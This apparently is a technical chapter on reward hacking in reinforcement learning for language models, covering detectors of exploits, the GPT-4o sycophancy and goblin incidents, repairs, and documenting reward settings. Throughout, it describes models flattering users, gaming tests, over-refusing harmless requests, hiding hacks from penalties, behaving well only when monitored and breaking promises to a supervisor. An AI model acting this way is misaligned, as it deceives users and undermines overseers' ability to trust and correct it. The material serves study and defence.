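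A designer also has to decide when a run counts as degenerate. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a run as degenerate if responses that exploit a known loophole outnumber correct ones, or if correctness has fallen below half the starting model's rate. The study repeats each run with several random seeds, reports the share of runs that fail, and measures performance again with the loophole closed. Repetition matters because if a quarter of all runs would go wrong, three runs will all look clean 42% of the time. The rule suits comparisons between methods but is too lenient as an alarm, since a policy that solves 60% of problems and exploits the loophole on 30% would pass.

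Any of these signs becomes less useful once the designer acts on it. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a metric used as a penalty or to stop training early itself comes under optimisation pressure. They describe one alternative, Evaluator Stress Tests, which apply controlled changes to the policy's outputs during training. For example, a designer might strip the headings from a response and see how much the score drops. It also seems wise to reserve at least one sign that is never used in training or stopping decisions.

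### Looking inside the reward model

Exploits and good answers can receive the same proxy reward, so the reward alone can't separate them. Beigi and colleagues collected 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with proxy rewards above 0.85. The reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, given only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. A classifier called the Auditor, which uses the reward model's internal activations, averaged 0.89 and 0.21. The activations evidently contain information about exploits that the final score leaves out.

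To train the Auditor, Beigi and colleagues set it against a second model, the Hacker, which learns to earn high rewards without being caught. The Auditor's examples of good responses come from the preference data. Its examples of exploits are the Hacker's responses with the highest values of

(1 − C) × G

G measures how far the response's reward exceeds that of the answer raters preferred. C measures how well the response's activations line up with the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. A response looks suspicious if G is high and C is low, which suggests that it scores well for reasons that don't resemble the raters'. This check needs no labelled exploits, but it could mislabel a good answer of a kind the raters never saw.

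During ordinary PPO training, a growing minority of the policy's responses moved into the suspicious region, reaching 26% for sycophancy, 40% for length and 42% for programming. The rest did not move, which may explain why averages are slow to change. Wang and colleagues describe a similar measure, the Cluster Separation Index, which uses extreme outliers in the activations as an early indicator of reward hacking. It is less clear how many steps of warning either measure gives in practice.

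### Working back from behaviour to reward

A different kind of audit needs only responses from before and after training. The tilting formula gives the ideal policy for a reward, and rearranging it gives the reward for a policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

In the earlier example with β = 1, nonsense rose from 1% to 56% of responses and good answers fell from 89% to 34%. The natural logarithms of the final share divided by the initial share are 4.03 for nonsense and −0.96 for good answers. They differ by about 5, so nonsense must have had a reward about 5 points higher. The actual rewards were 6 and 1. This calculation requires only counts of the responses, not access to the reward model.

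Real responses rarely repeat, so counting them doesn't work. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to pick out the one response in a set of five that came from the policy after RLHF. The other four come from the policy before RLHF. The network can do this well only if its scores follow the ratio in the formula. In tests with five known reward models and Llama-2-7B, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and real rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Policies trained on the reconstructed rewards were almost as good as the originals, winning 46% to 49% of comparisons with them.

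They then split the reconstructed score into positive or negative contributions from thousands of features. A feature counts as part of a hack if it adds to the reward of known hacked responses and its contribution there is at least two standard deviations above normal. For a policy that padded its answers, they flagged 22 features, which fell into groups such as restatement and unnecessary caveats. For an overcautious policy, they flagged 19, mostly refusal templates, hedging and safety phrases.

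The next table compares three ways of detecting hacked responses. Each figure is the chance that a method ranks a random hacked response as more suspicious than a random unhacked one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Kind of hack | Proxy reward | Simple heuristic | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overoptimisation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Padding | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
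| Excessive refusal | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Length was a fairly good sign of padding, but simple heuristics did little better than guessing on the other two. The flagged features had an advantage, though, because the method needs 100 to 500 examples of a hack to find the features behind it. Because it needs these examples and runs only after training, the method looks better suited to explaining a known exploit than to discovering a new one.

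### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed its tests.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

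The designer has to test reward changes together as well as separately, because a combination can create a degenerate optimum that none of the changes creates alone. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply 0.5 points below an honest one, and three changes each shift the balance by 0.2 points in favour of flattery. Flattery still scores 0.3 points lower with any one change and 0.1 lower with any two, but 0.1 higher with all three. At β = 0.1, the odds of flattery rise to 2.7 times their starting value with all three changes, but fall to about a twentieth of it with only one.

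OpenAI did test the combination, but none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and in an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The A/B result was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the model had just been trained on the same kind of feedback, so the test partly measured the proxy reward again.

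Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive metrics over their impressions and launched the model, which it later called "the wrong call". The testers' unease was reason enough to delay the launch for a targeted test, even though it didn't identify the fault. OpenAI could, for instance, have compared the old and new models on prompts from users who are angry or mistaken.

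The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough from early use to change the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), and the change reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good.

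### How the goblins spread

The fault in the second case was much milder and took months to explain. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

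Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found most of them in responses from "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose, whose system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as everything else.

OpenAI suspected training because mentions of the creatures had been increasing from one model to the next, although the prompt alone might have explained a playful style. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the audited datasets, it scored responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without.

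OpenAI doesn't report how large the difference was. The comparison also can't show whether the reward favoured the creatures or a playful style that happened to include them. Swapping "goblin" for a neutral word and rescoring the response would distinguish between these explanations. Either way, training on the reward would make goblins more common.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the reward only to samples with it. Since this happened within a single stage of training, the policy must have generalised. OpenAI also describes a slower route, from one model to the next. Some of a model's responses are used for supervised fine-tuning, so the next model can start with a tic that reinforcement learning rewarded in an earlier one. A search of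 GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentioning the creatures and filtered them out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against doing so to its Codex prompt. This fits the explanation that reused training data caused the habit, but OpenAI doesn't report testing it by training a model without that data.

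### From a symptom to its cause

The goblin investigation can be turned into a procedure for other faults.

1. Turn the complaint into something countable. A program can count a word, while flattery needs a grader that people have checked on a sample. Compare the count with the reference policy's and with earlier models', and include a few related behaviours, since the first one noticed may not be the only one.

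2. Find where it is concentrated. Split the responses by model version, system prompt, topic and language, and compare rates per response. An even spread suggests a cause that affects all of training, such as the main reward or the pretraining data. A cluster narrows the search to whatever is special about that group.

3. Compare rewards for the same prompt. Score rollouts with and without the behaviour on each reward component separately. This is the covariance audit from the section on preference data, applied to a real run. If no component favours the behaviour, the cause is more likely to be the data or the optimiser.

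4. Edit the behaviour out and score again. If the reward barely changes, the behaviour is probably only accompanying something else that earns the reward, and a penalty on the behaviour alone would leave that cause in place.

5. Plot the behaviour over the saved checkpoints, with and without the condition in which it first appeared. The step where it starts to climb can be matched with changes to the reward or the prompts. A rise outside the condition means that removing the condition won't be enough.

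6. Search the training data, including data prepared for models that are still in training. Read the matches before deleting them, because some, like the frogs, will be legitimate.

OpenAI's deployment process for GPT-4o lacked a sycophancy grader, which the first step of the procedure would have required. With one, OpenAI could have run the third and fourth steps on the thumbs-up reward before the launch.

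### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Time needed | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Hours | The learned habit, the reward and the data |
| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | The faulty reward, for the next model |
| Removing or reweighting the signal | A new training run | The learned habit, if training continues from the same policy |
| Filtering the data | A new training run | Variants that the filter doesn't cover |
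| Relabelling and retraining the reward model | New comparisons and a new training run | Exploits that nobody has found |

An instruction in the prompt or a rollback limits the harm while the designer looks for the cause. OpenAI used both for GPT-4o. A rollback is better when the fault is serious and the previous version was sound, although it also discards the update's improvements. An instruction works only when it is in the prompt, and in the goblin case OpenAI published a command that lets users start Codex without it.

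Removing a faulty reward doesn't necessarily remove the habit it produced. If training continues from the hacked policy, with a KL penalty that keeps the new policy close to it, then under the tilting formula a habit that no longer affects the reward stays just as common. To make the habit rarer, the designer can go back to an earlier checkpoint or subtract a penalty from the reward of responses that show it. A penalty of β · log k divides the odds of the habit by k, so at β = 0.1 a penalty of 0.23 points divides them by ten.

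In *IR³*, Beigi and colleagues tested repairs of this kind on hacked policies. They either dropped the flagged features from the reward or subtracted them as a penalty. Dropping them raised the gold reward from 3.52 to 4.21 and cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 10.8%. Subtracting them raised the gold reward to 4.38 and cut refusals to 8.2%. A third repair raised the gold reward to 4.12 with about half the computation. It drew several responses to each prompt from the hacked policy, picked the one with the highest reward after the penalty, and fine-tuned the policy on these picks, leaving out any that still got too much of their reward from the flagged features.

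A penalty needs more care than a deletion, because penalising whatever a detector flags can teach a policy to conceal the behaviour instead of dropping it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a detector without a penalty. When the detector flags a rollout, training changes only a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes afterwards. In the paper's experiments, which covered only small models and simple detectors, deleting these parameters could prevent even hacks that the detector had missed, while the model still learned the task.

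The most familiar repair is to retrain the reward model on the exploits. Beigi and colleagues compared this with using the Auditor during training to multiply each reward by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's estimate that the response is genuine and γ sets how strict the penalty is. With γ = 2 and the average estimates above, a genuine response keeps 79% of its reward and an exploit keeps 4%. The table shows results for Llama 3.1-8B, in percentages except for helpfulness, which is a score.

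| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Programs that game the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 |
| Reward gated by the Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 |

Both repairs used exploits from the same Hacker, so the gate seems to add something that retraining doesn't. It still misses 5% to 9% of exploits, and it stays fixed during training, so the policy could learn to rely on those in a longer run. The multiplication also works only for positive rewards, because multiplying an exploit's negative score by a number close to zero raises it.

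Sometimes the form of the reward is at fault, and more labels of the same kind won't help. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. They first tried two ways of scoring each investigation separately, and the policy exploited both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target and made half of the training targets harmless. The comparisons were harder to exploit, and the harmless targets were necessary to keep false alarms rare. The final version scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, where the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0.

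After any repair, the designer should repeat the count that identified the fault, run the gold evaluation and look for the next exploit. A single clean run is still weak evidence, for the same reason as before the repair.

### Why small hacks matter

Policies can carry what they learn from one exploit into other tasks. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments with the Hacker, training on programming exploits alone raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised test gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Part of the rise in sycophancy may come from general damage to the model, which could also make it give up correct answers more easily when a user objects.

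Anthropic studied more serious effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. Beigi and colleagues cite it for the finding that a model that learns to exploit rewards in one area can later behave well when monitored and pursue other aims when unobserved. Hu and colleagues cite it on sabotage of research. One mitigation is inoculation prompting, in which the designer tells the model in the training prompt that the exploit is acceptable there, so that using it no longer violates instructions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a partial remedy that can still lead to unwanted generalisation. Inoculation prompting also leaves the exploit in place, so the designer still has to repair the reward.

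In their own study, Apollo Research and OpenAI examine a possible cause of such spread. A model may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model acts just like one that follows its developers' intentions. To distinguish the two, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers taught these beliefs through training because a capable model might treat a statement in the prompt as a test.

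They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The task gave the model an incentive to break a promise to its supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task, rather than honesty, multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68 late in training and about 2 early on. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often as it did in the first case, so the main finding is that it would become honest if it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

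Learning to hack seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's supposed preferences. The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit rewards. It shifted by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This makes repairs harder to judge, because a corrected reward may teach such a model only what this grader rewards, and its behaviour could change again when it expects a different grader or none.

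The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to say why. One hypothesis, based on a mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, is that more diverse training favours reward-seeking because reasoning about the grader can increase reward in every environment, while a trick that works in only one environment is reinforced only there.

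Recent measurements of cheating are hard to compare because they count different things. Højmark and colleagues report that two o3 checkpoints acted to please the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts, but on tests designed to provoke this. For Claude Opus 4.8, they cite a monitor of internal activations that found signs of grader awareness, which isn't itself cheating, in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. They also cite the evaluator METR, which detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Hu and colleagues add that reward hacks have in some cases caused real incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform.

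Measuring how common a trait is doesn't explain why training makes it more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that aims to measure each training pressure that spreads a trait, so that developers can act on the one responsible. The covariance formula from the section on preference data covers only the simpler case of an ideal policy and a single reward. In the goblin case, OpenAI would have needed to know how much the Nerdy reward, generalisation within a run, and reused data each contributed to the increase. Its audit identified all three routes but did not measure their shares.

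## Which settings are chosen by judgement

A designer who follows every procedure described so far must still set a KL coefficient, a weight for each reward and a length at which penalties begin. Developers find some of these numbers by experiment, copy others from earlier papers and choose the rest by judgement. Their published recipes don't always make clear how they chose each number.

### What published recipes explain

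OpenAI described InstructGPT's settings in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Olmo 3* (2025), about open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), about reasoning models from NVIDIA, also give reasons for some of their choices. The table adds DeepSeek's R1-Zero for comparison.

| Recipe | KL coefficient | Reward | Length of run or choice of checkpoint | Reason given |
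|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.02 | Reward model's score, plus a term for predicting pretraining text (weight 27.8) | 256,000 rollouts | Tests of other values |
| R1-Zero | 0.001, with a new reference policy every 400 steps | Correct answer and format, equal weight | 10,400 steps | For using rules: learned rewards had proved open to hacking |
| *Olmo 3* | None | 0 or 1 for mathematics and precise instructions, test results for code, 0 to 1 from a judge model for chat | In the preference-tuning stage, benchmarks and informal "vibe-tests" | For dropping the penalty: earlier papers, and no harm seen |
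| *Nemotron-Cascade*, early runs | 0.001 | Score of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, reshaped | Best checkpoint before collapse | Comparison of runs |

A larger KL coefficient in this table doesn't necessarily mean a more cautious run, because the rewards are on different scales. OpenAI subtracted its penalty from a reward model's score, which has an arbitrary scale, whereas R1-Zero earned points for passing checks, which GRPO then rescaled. The divergence a run reaches is easier to compare. *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) gives a divergence that stayed below 0.3 over 150 steps for a vision-language model trained without a KL penalty. Such a figure should specify whether it is per token or per answer, because 0.3 per token would add up to 150 over a 500-token answer.

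OpenAI's tests did more to rule out bad values than to identify the best one. KL coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results. On the smallest model, a pretraining weight of 20 or more reversed the losses from reinforcement learning on public benchmarks. Other teams search less. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes its search as minimal and uses 0.02 and 0.03 because the gold reward improved somewhat at those values.

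Developers can copy a setting into a situation where the original reason for it no longer applies. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets the KL coefficient to 0 because earlier work found that the penalty can do harm when the reward is exact. Rewards are fairly exact when a program checks a mathematical answer. *Olmo 3* also calls dropping the penalty common practice, but some of its rewards come from a judge model scoring chat, and those scores are far from exact.

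The paper's own results cast some doubt on its claim that removing the KL penalty did not lead to overoptimisation. During the final stage of training, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, a chat model from the same project, improved from 23.3% to 57.9% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, while its length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 69.7 to 59.8. The designers may have considered this a good trade. A KL penalty might not have prevented the loss, but testing that would require a matched run with the penalty.

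In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), however, GRPO collapsed without the penalty when rewards were sparse and came only at the end. Those experiments trained models from scratch and penalised distance from the policy that had produced the rollouts, so they show that a penalty can stabilise training but provide little evidence about overoptimisation.

The best value can also change with the reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that a KL penalty and a reshaped reward helped with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. With a 72-billion-parameter one, leaving them out worked about as well or slightly better. The policy differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model. Picking each method's best checkpoint before collapse also leaves later instability out of the comparison, whereas the PAR experiments compared final checkpoints, which include its effects.

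Length penalties vary even more. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that responses grew quickly during RLHF, mostly in the reasoning, although the reward model judged only the final answer. The developers then gave high-quality responses a bonus for being shorter than others to the same prompt, with separate weights for reasoning and answer. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five runs without a KL penalty, two of which had no shaping at all. In another, a response that scored at or below its group's average lost up to 0.25 points once it passed 32,768 tokens. The developers added a further length term late in that run, before the reported checkpoint, and anyone who repeats the run needs to know when and why they added it.

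Even open recipes usually leave out how people judged the responses. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He calls the design of the rating interface "more of an art than a science", because few people have studied how small changes to it affect raters.

### How designers arrive at a reward

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. To see how trial and error affects the result, they used a small grid world in which an agent tries to spend as few of its 200 steps hungry as possible. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. A reward function assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

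Researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents avoided hunger. They then changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked the functions again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a Kendall correlation of 0.07. Ignoring ties, this means that a pair of functions kept its order only 53.5% of the time. One function kept agents fed for about 3% of the training steps with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 24% with 0.8. For 107 reward functions that people had written, the correlations between the rankings from pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

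Those 107 rewards came from a study in which 30 participants had an hour to design a reward for the same task. For 53% of the participants, the best policy under their reward failed the task in at least one layout. The main cause was that they scored each situation by how good it looked, without considering how rewards add up. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at every step, and the best policy under this reward is never to eat.

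Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) had overfitted their reward to an algorithm or its settings. I would put less weight on this figure. It counts anyone who had tried and dropped a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Each dropped reward therefore had three chances to do better, and the required margin was only 2% of the training steps. The participants were also mostly students, and passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify as an expert.

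*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, tests designers' intuitions more directly. It studies systems in which a language model writes a reward program for a simulated robot, trains a policy on it and revises the program. The researchers tested 30 design choices, taken from published methods and their own ideas, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped. Many results were inconclusive, so some of the other 26 may help a little, but how sensible a choice sounded was a poor guide to whether it worked.

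### How far this carries over to language models

The near-zero correlations probably don't carry over to language models. A language model usually gets one undiscounted reward per answer, so the drinking mistake can't occur, but it can for agents that gain or lose points at every turn. One of the Nemotron 3.5 Super runs, for example, penalized long turns.

The effect of reward weights seems to depend on the algorithm in mathematics too. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, equal weights sharply lowered accuracy with GRPO but hardly changed it with PPO. A designer who changes the algorithm should therefore retest the reward.

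Advice that works for robots can also fail for chatbots. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that keeping the checkpoint with the highest training reward was one of the four choices that clearly helped. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs with a weak grader, the same rule would have kept a checkpoint from after the panel's scores had peaked.

### Values, predictions and tuning

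Choosing a setting can involve making a value judgement about what counts as a good answer, predicting which exploit will appear, or tuning a coefficient. Running more experiments helps with some of these more than others.

OpenAI told the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, it told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". An experiment could measure how many refusals and false claims each order produces, but it can't determine which order is right, because that depends on values.

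The tool-use reward for Nemotron 3.5 Super contains a similar judgement. An agent that causes an unrequested side effect gets 0.25c − 0.25, where c appears to be the share of required criteria it met. An agent that does everything asked but causes a side effect therefore gets 0, the same as one that achieves nothing and causes no side effect, although some users would prefer the finished task.

Surveys can at least show how widely people share a value. In a small study for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated videos of simulated robots. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot completed the task, and at only 0.54 on whether it did so naturally. But people's stated preferences may not be their true ones. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which proposes a way to compare a reward with a person's preferences, warns that the comparison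 can then mislead.

A training run can show whether a prediction is right, but only for the policy, reward and training length used. For example, the length of the reasoning changed in the Nemotron 3 Nano run even though the reward model saw only the final answer, so a prediction that it would stay the same would have been wrong. A run in which a predicted exploit doesn't appear is weaker evidence, because the exploit might still appear in a longer run or with a more capable policy.

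With a gold measure and enough computing power, experiments could settle most tuning questions, but they cost too much. *Olmo 3* reports that its reinforcement learning experiments were too long and expensive to test every combination of data and algorithm, so the team ran individual datasets for 500 to 1,000 steps, tested new algorithmic ideas mainly on mathematics, and checked the full mixture from time to time. Such tests could miss harm that appears late in training or only in chat.

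A full run for the 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 days at first and six after improvements to the software. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* allowed 40 training runs for one full search. At six days each, 40 runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, one after another, would take 240 days. Robot simulations take far less compute, so researchers can test 30 design choices there.

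Tuning also often involves a hidden value judgement. A checkpoint that gains 35 points in mathematics and loses 10 in chat is better only for someone who cares enough about mathematics. A team that picks the checkpoint with the highest average score makes that judgement when it chooses which benchmarks to average.

### Expert taste as evidence

Experienced designers often rely on taste, a sense they can't fully explain that a model is behaving well or badly. Taste can reflect objectives that nobody measured, as when OpenAI's testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off. It may also draw on many unpublished failed runs. *Olmo 3* formally includes this kind of judgement, in the form of "vibe-tests", alongside benchmarks.

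Plausible intuitions about rewards often failed when tested in the studies above, which is a reason for caution. Stories about good taste are also a biased sample, because people remember the testers who were right about GPT-4o, but hardly anyone records the times when testers felt uneasy and nothing was wrong.

Suppose one launch in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of faulty models and 20% of sound ones. If testers feel uneasy about a model, the chance that it has a serious fault rises from 10% to 31%. That would justify delaying the launch for a targeted test, though the model would still probably be sound. These rates are invented, and a company can replace them with real ones only if it records its testers' judgements.

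### Recording each choice

A short record of each setting would let others check it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a reward is only an observation about what its designer wants, and that others should interpret it in the context the designer wrote it for. Booth and colleagues' results support this. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of participants' rewards encoded the task correctly, but only 47% did so in every layout. Designers should therefore record which prompts they had in mind.

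Here is an invented record for the KL coefficient of a writing assistant.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | β = 0.05 |
| Scale | Rewards for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1.2; the final KL divergence is 14 per response |
| Intended use | Emails and short reports in English, not fiction |
| Alternatives tried | 0.02 and 0.1, one run each |
| Evidence | People preferred the new model on 58%, 61% and 57% of 400 prompts, for β = 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 |
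| Reason | Judgement: the differences are within the noise, so we took the middle value |
| Value judgement | A short email that omits a courtesy is better than a long one that includes it; two of five reviewers disagreed |
| Prediction | 70% chance that padding will be the first exploit we find |
| Changes during the run | Length penalty added at step 600, after readers complained |

The standard error of each win rate is about 2.5 percentage points, so the results don't show that 0.05 is the best value of β. If the team had recorded only that it tuned β, another team might copy 0.05 as an established result. Knowing how many alternatives the team tried helps readers judge how much of the best result may be due to luck. Researchers can also test their judgement by giving probabilities with their predictions. If it is well calibrated, about 14 of every 20 predictions made at 70% should come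 true.

Keeping the measure of success separate from the training reward also helps. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. The designer can then change the training reward without changing what counts as success.

Knox and colleagues suggest that writing out the whole specification may give the designer insights. They also suspect that papers with missing details tend to have worse rewards, but they haven't tested this. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows that a shared format is practical, at least in research on robots. It represents 14 published methods as short configuration files, so another researcher can change one line and rerun the comparison.

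Companies may not want to publish such records, because a list of known exploits could help people misuse a model and a good recipe has commercial value. They could instead keep the records internally and show them to an outside auditor. They would have to write each entry before seeing the results, because it is easy to find a good reason for a setting once the run has gone well.
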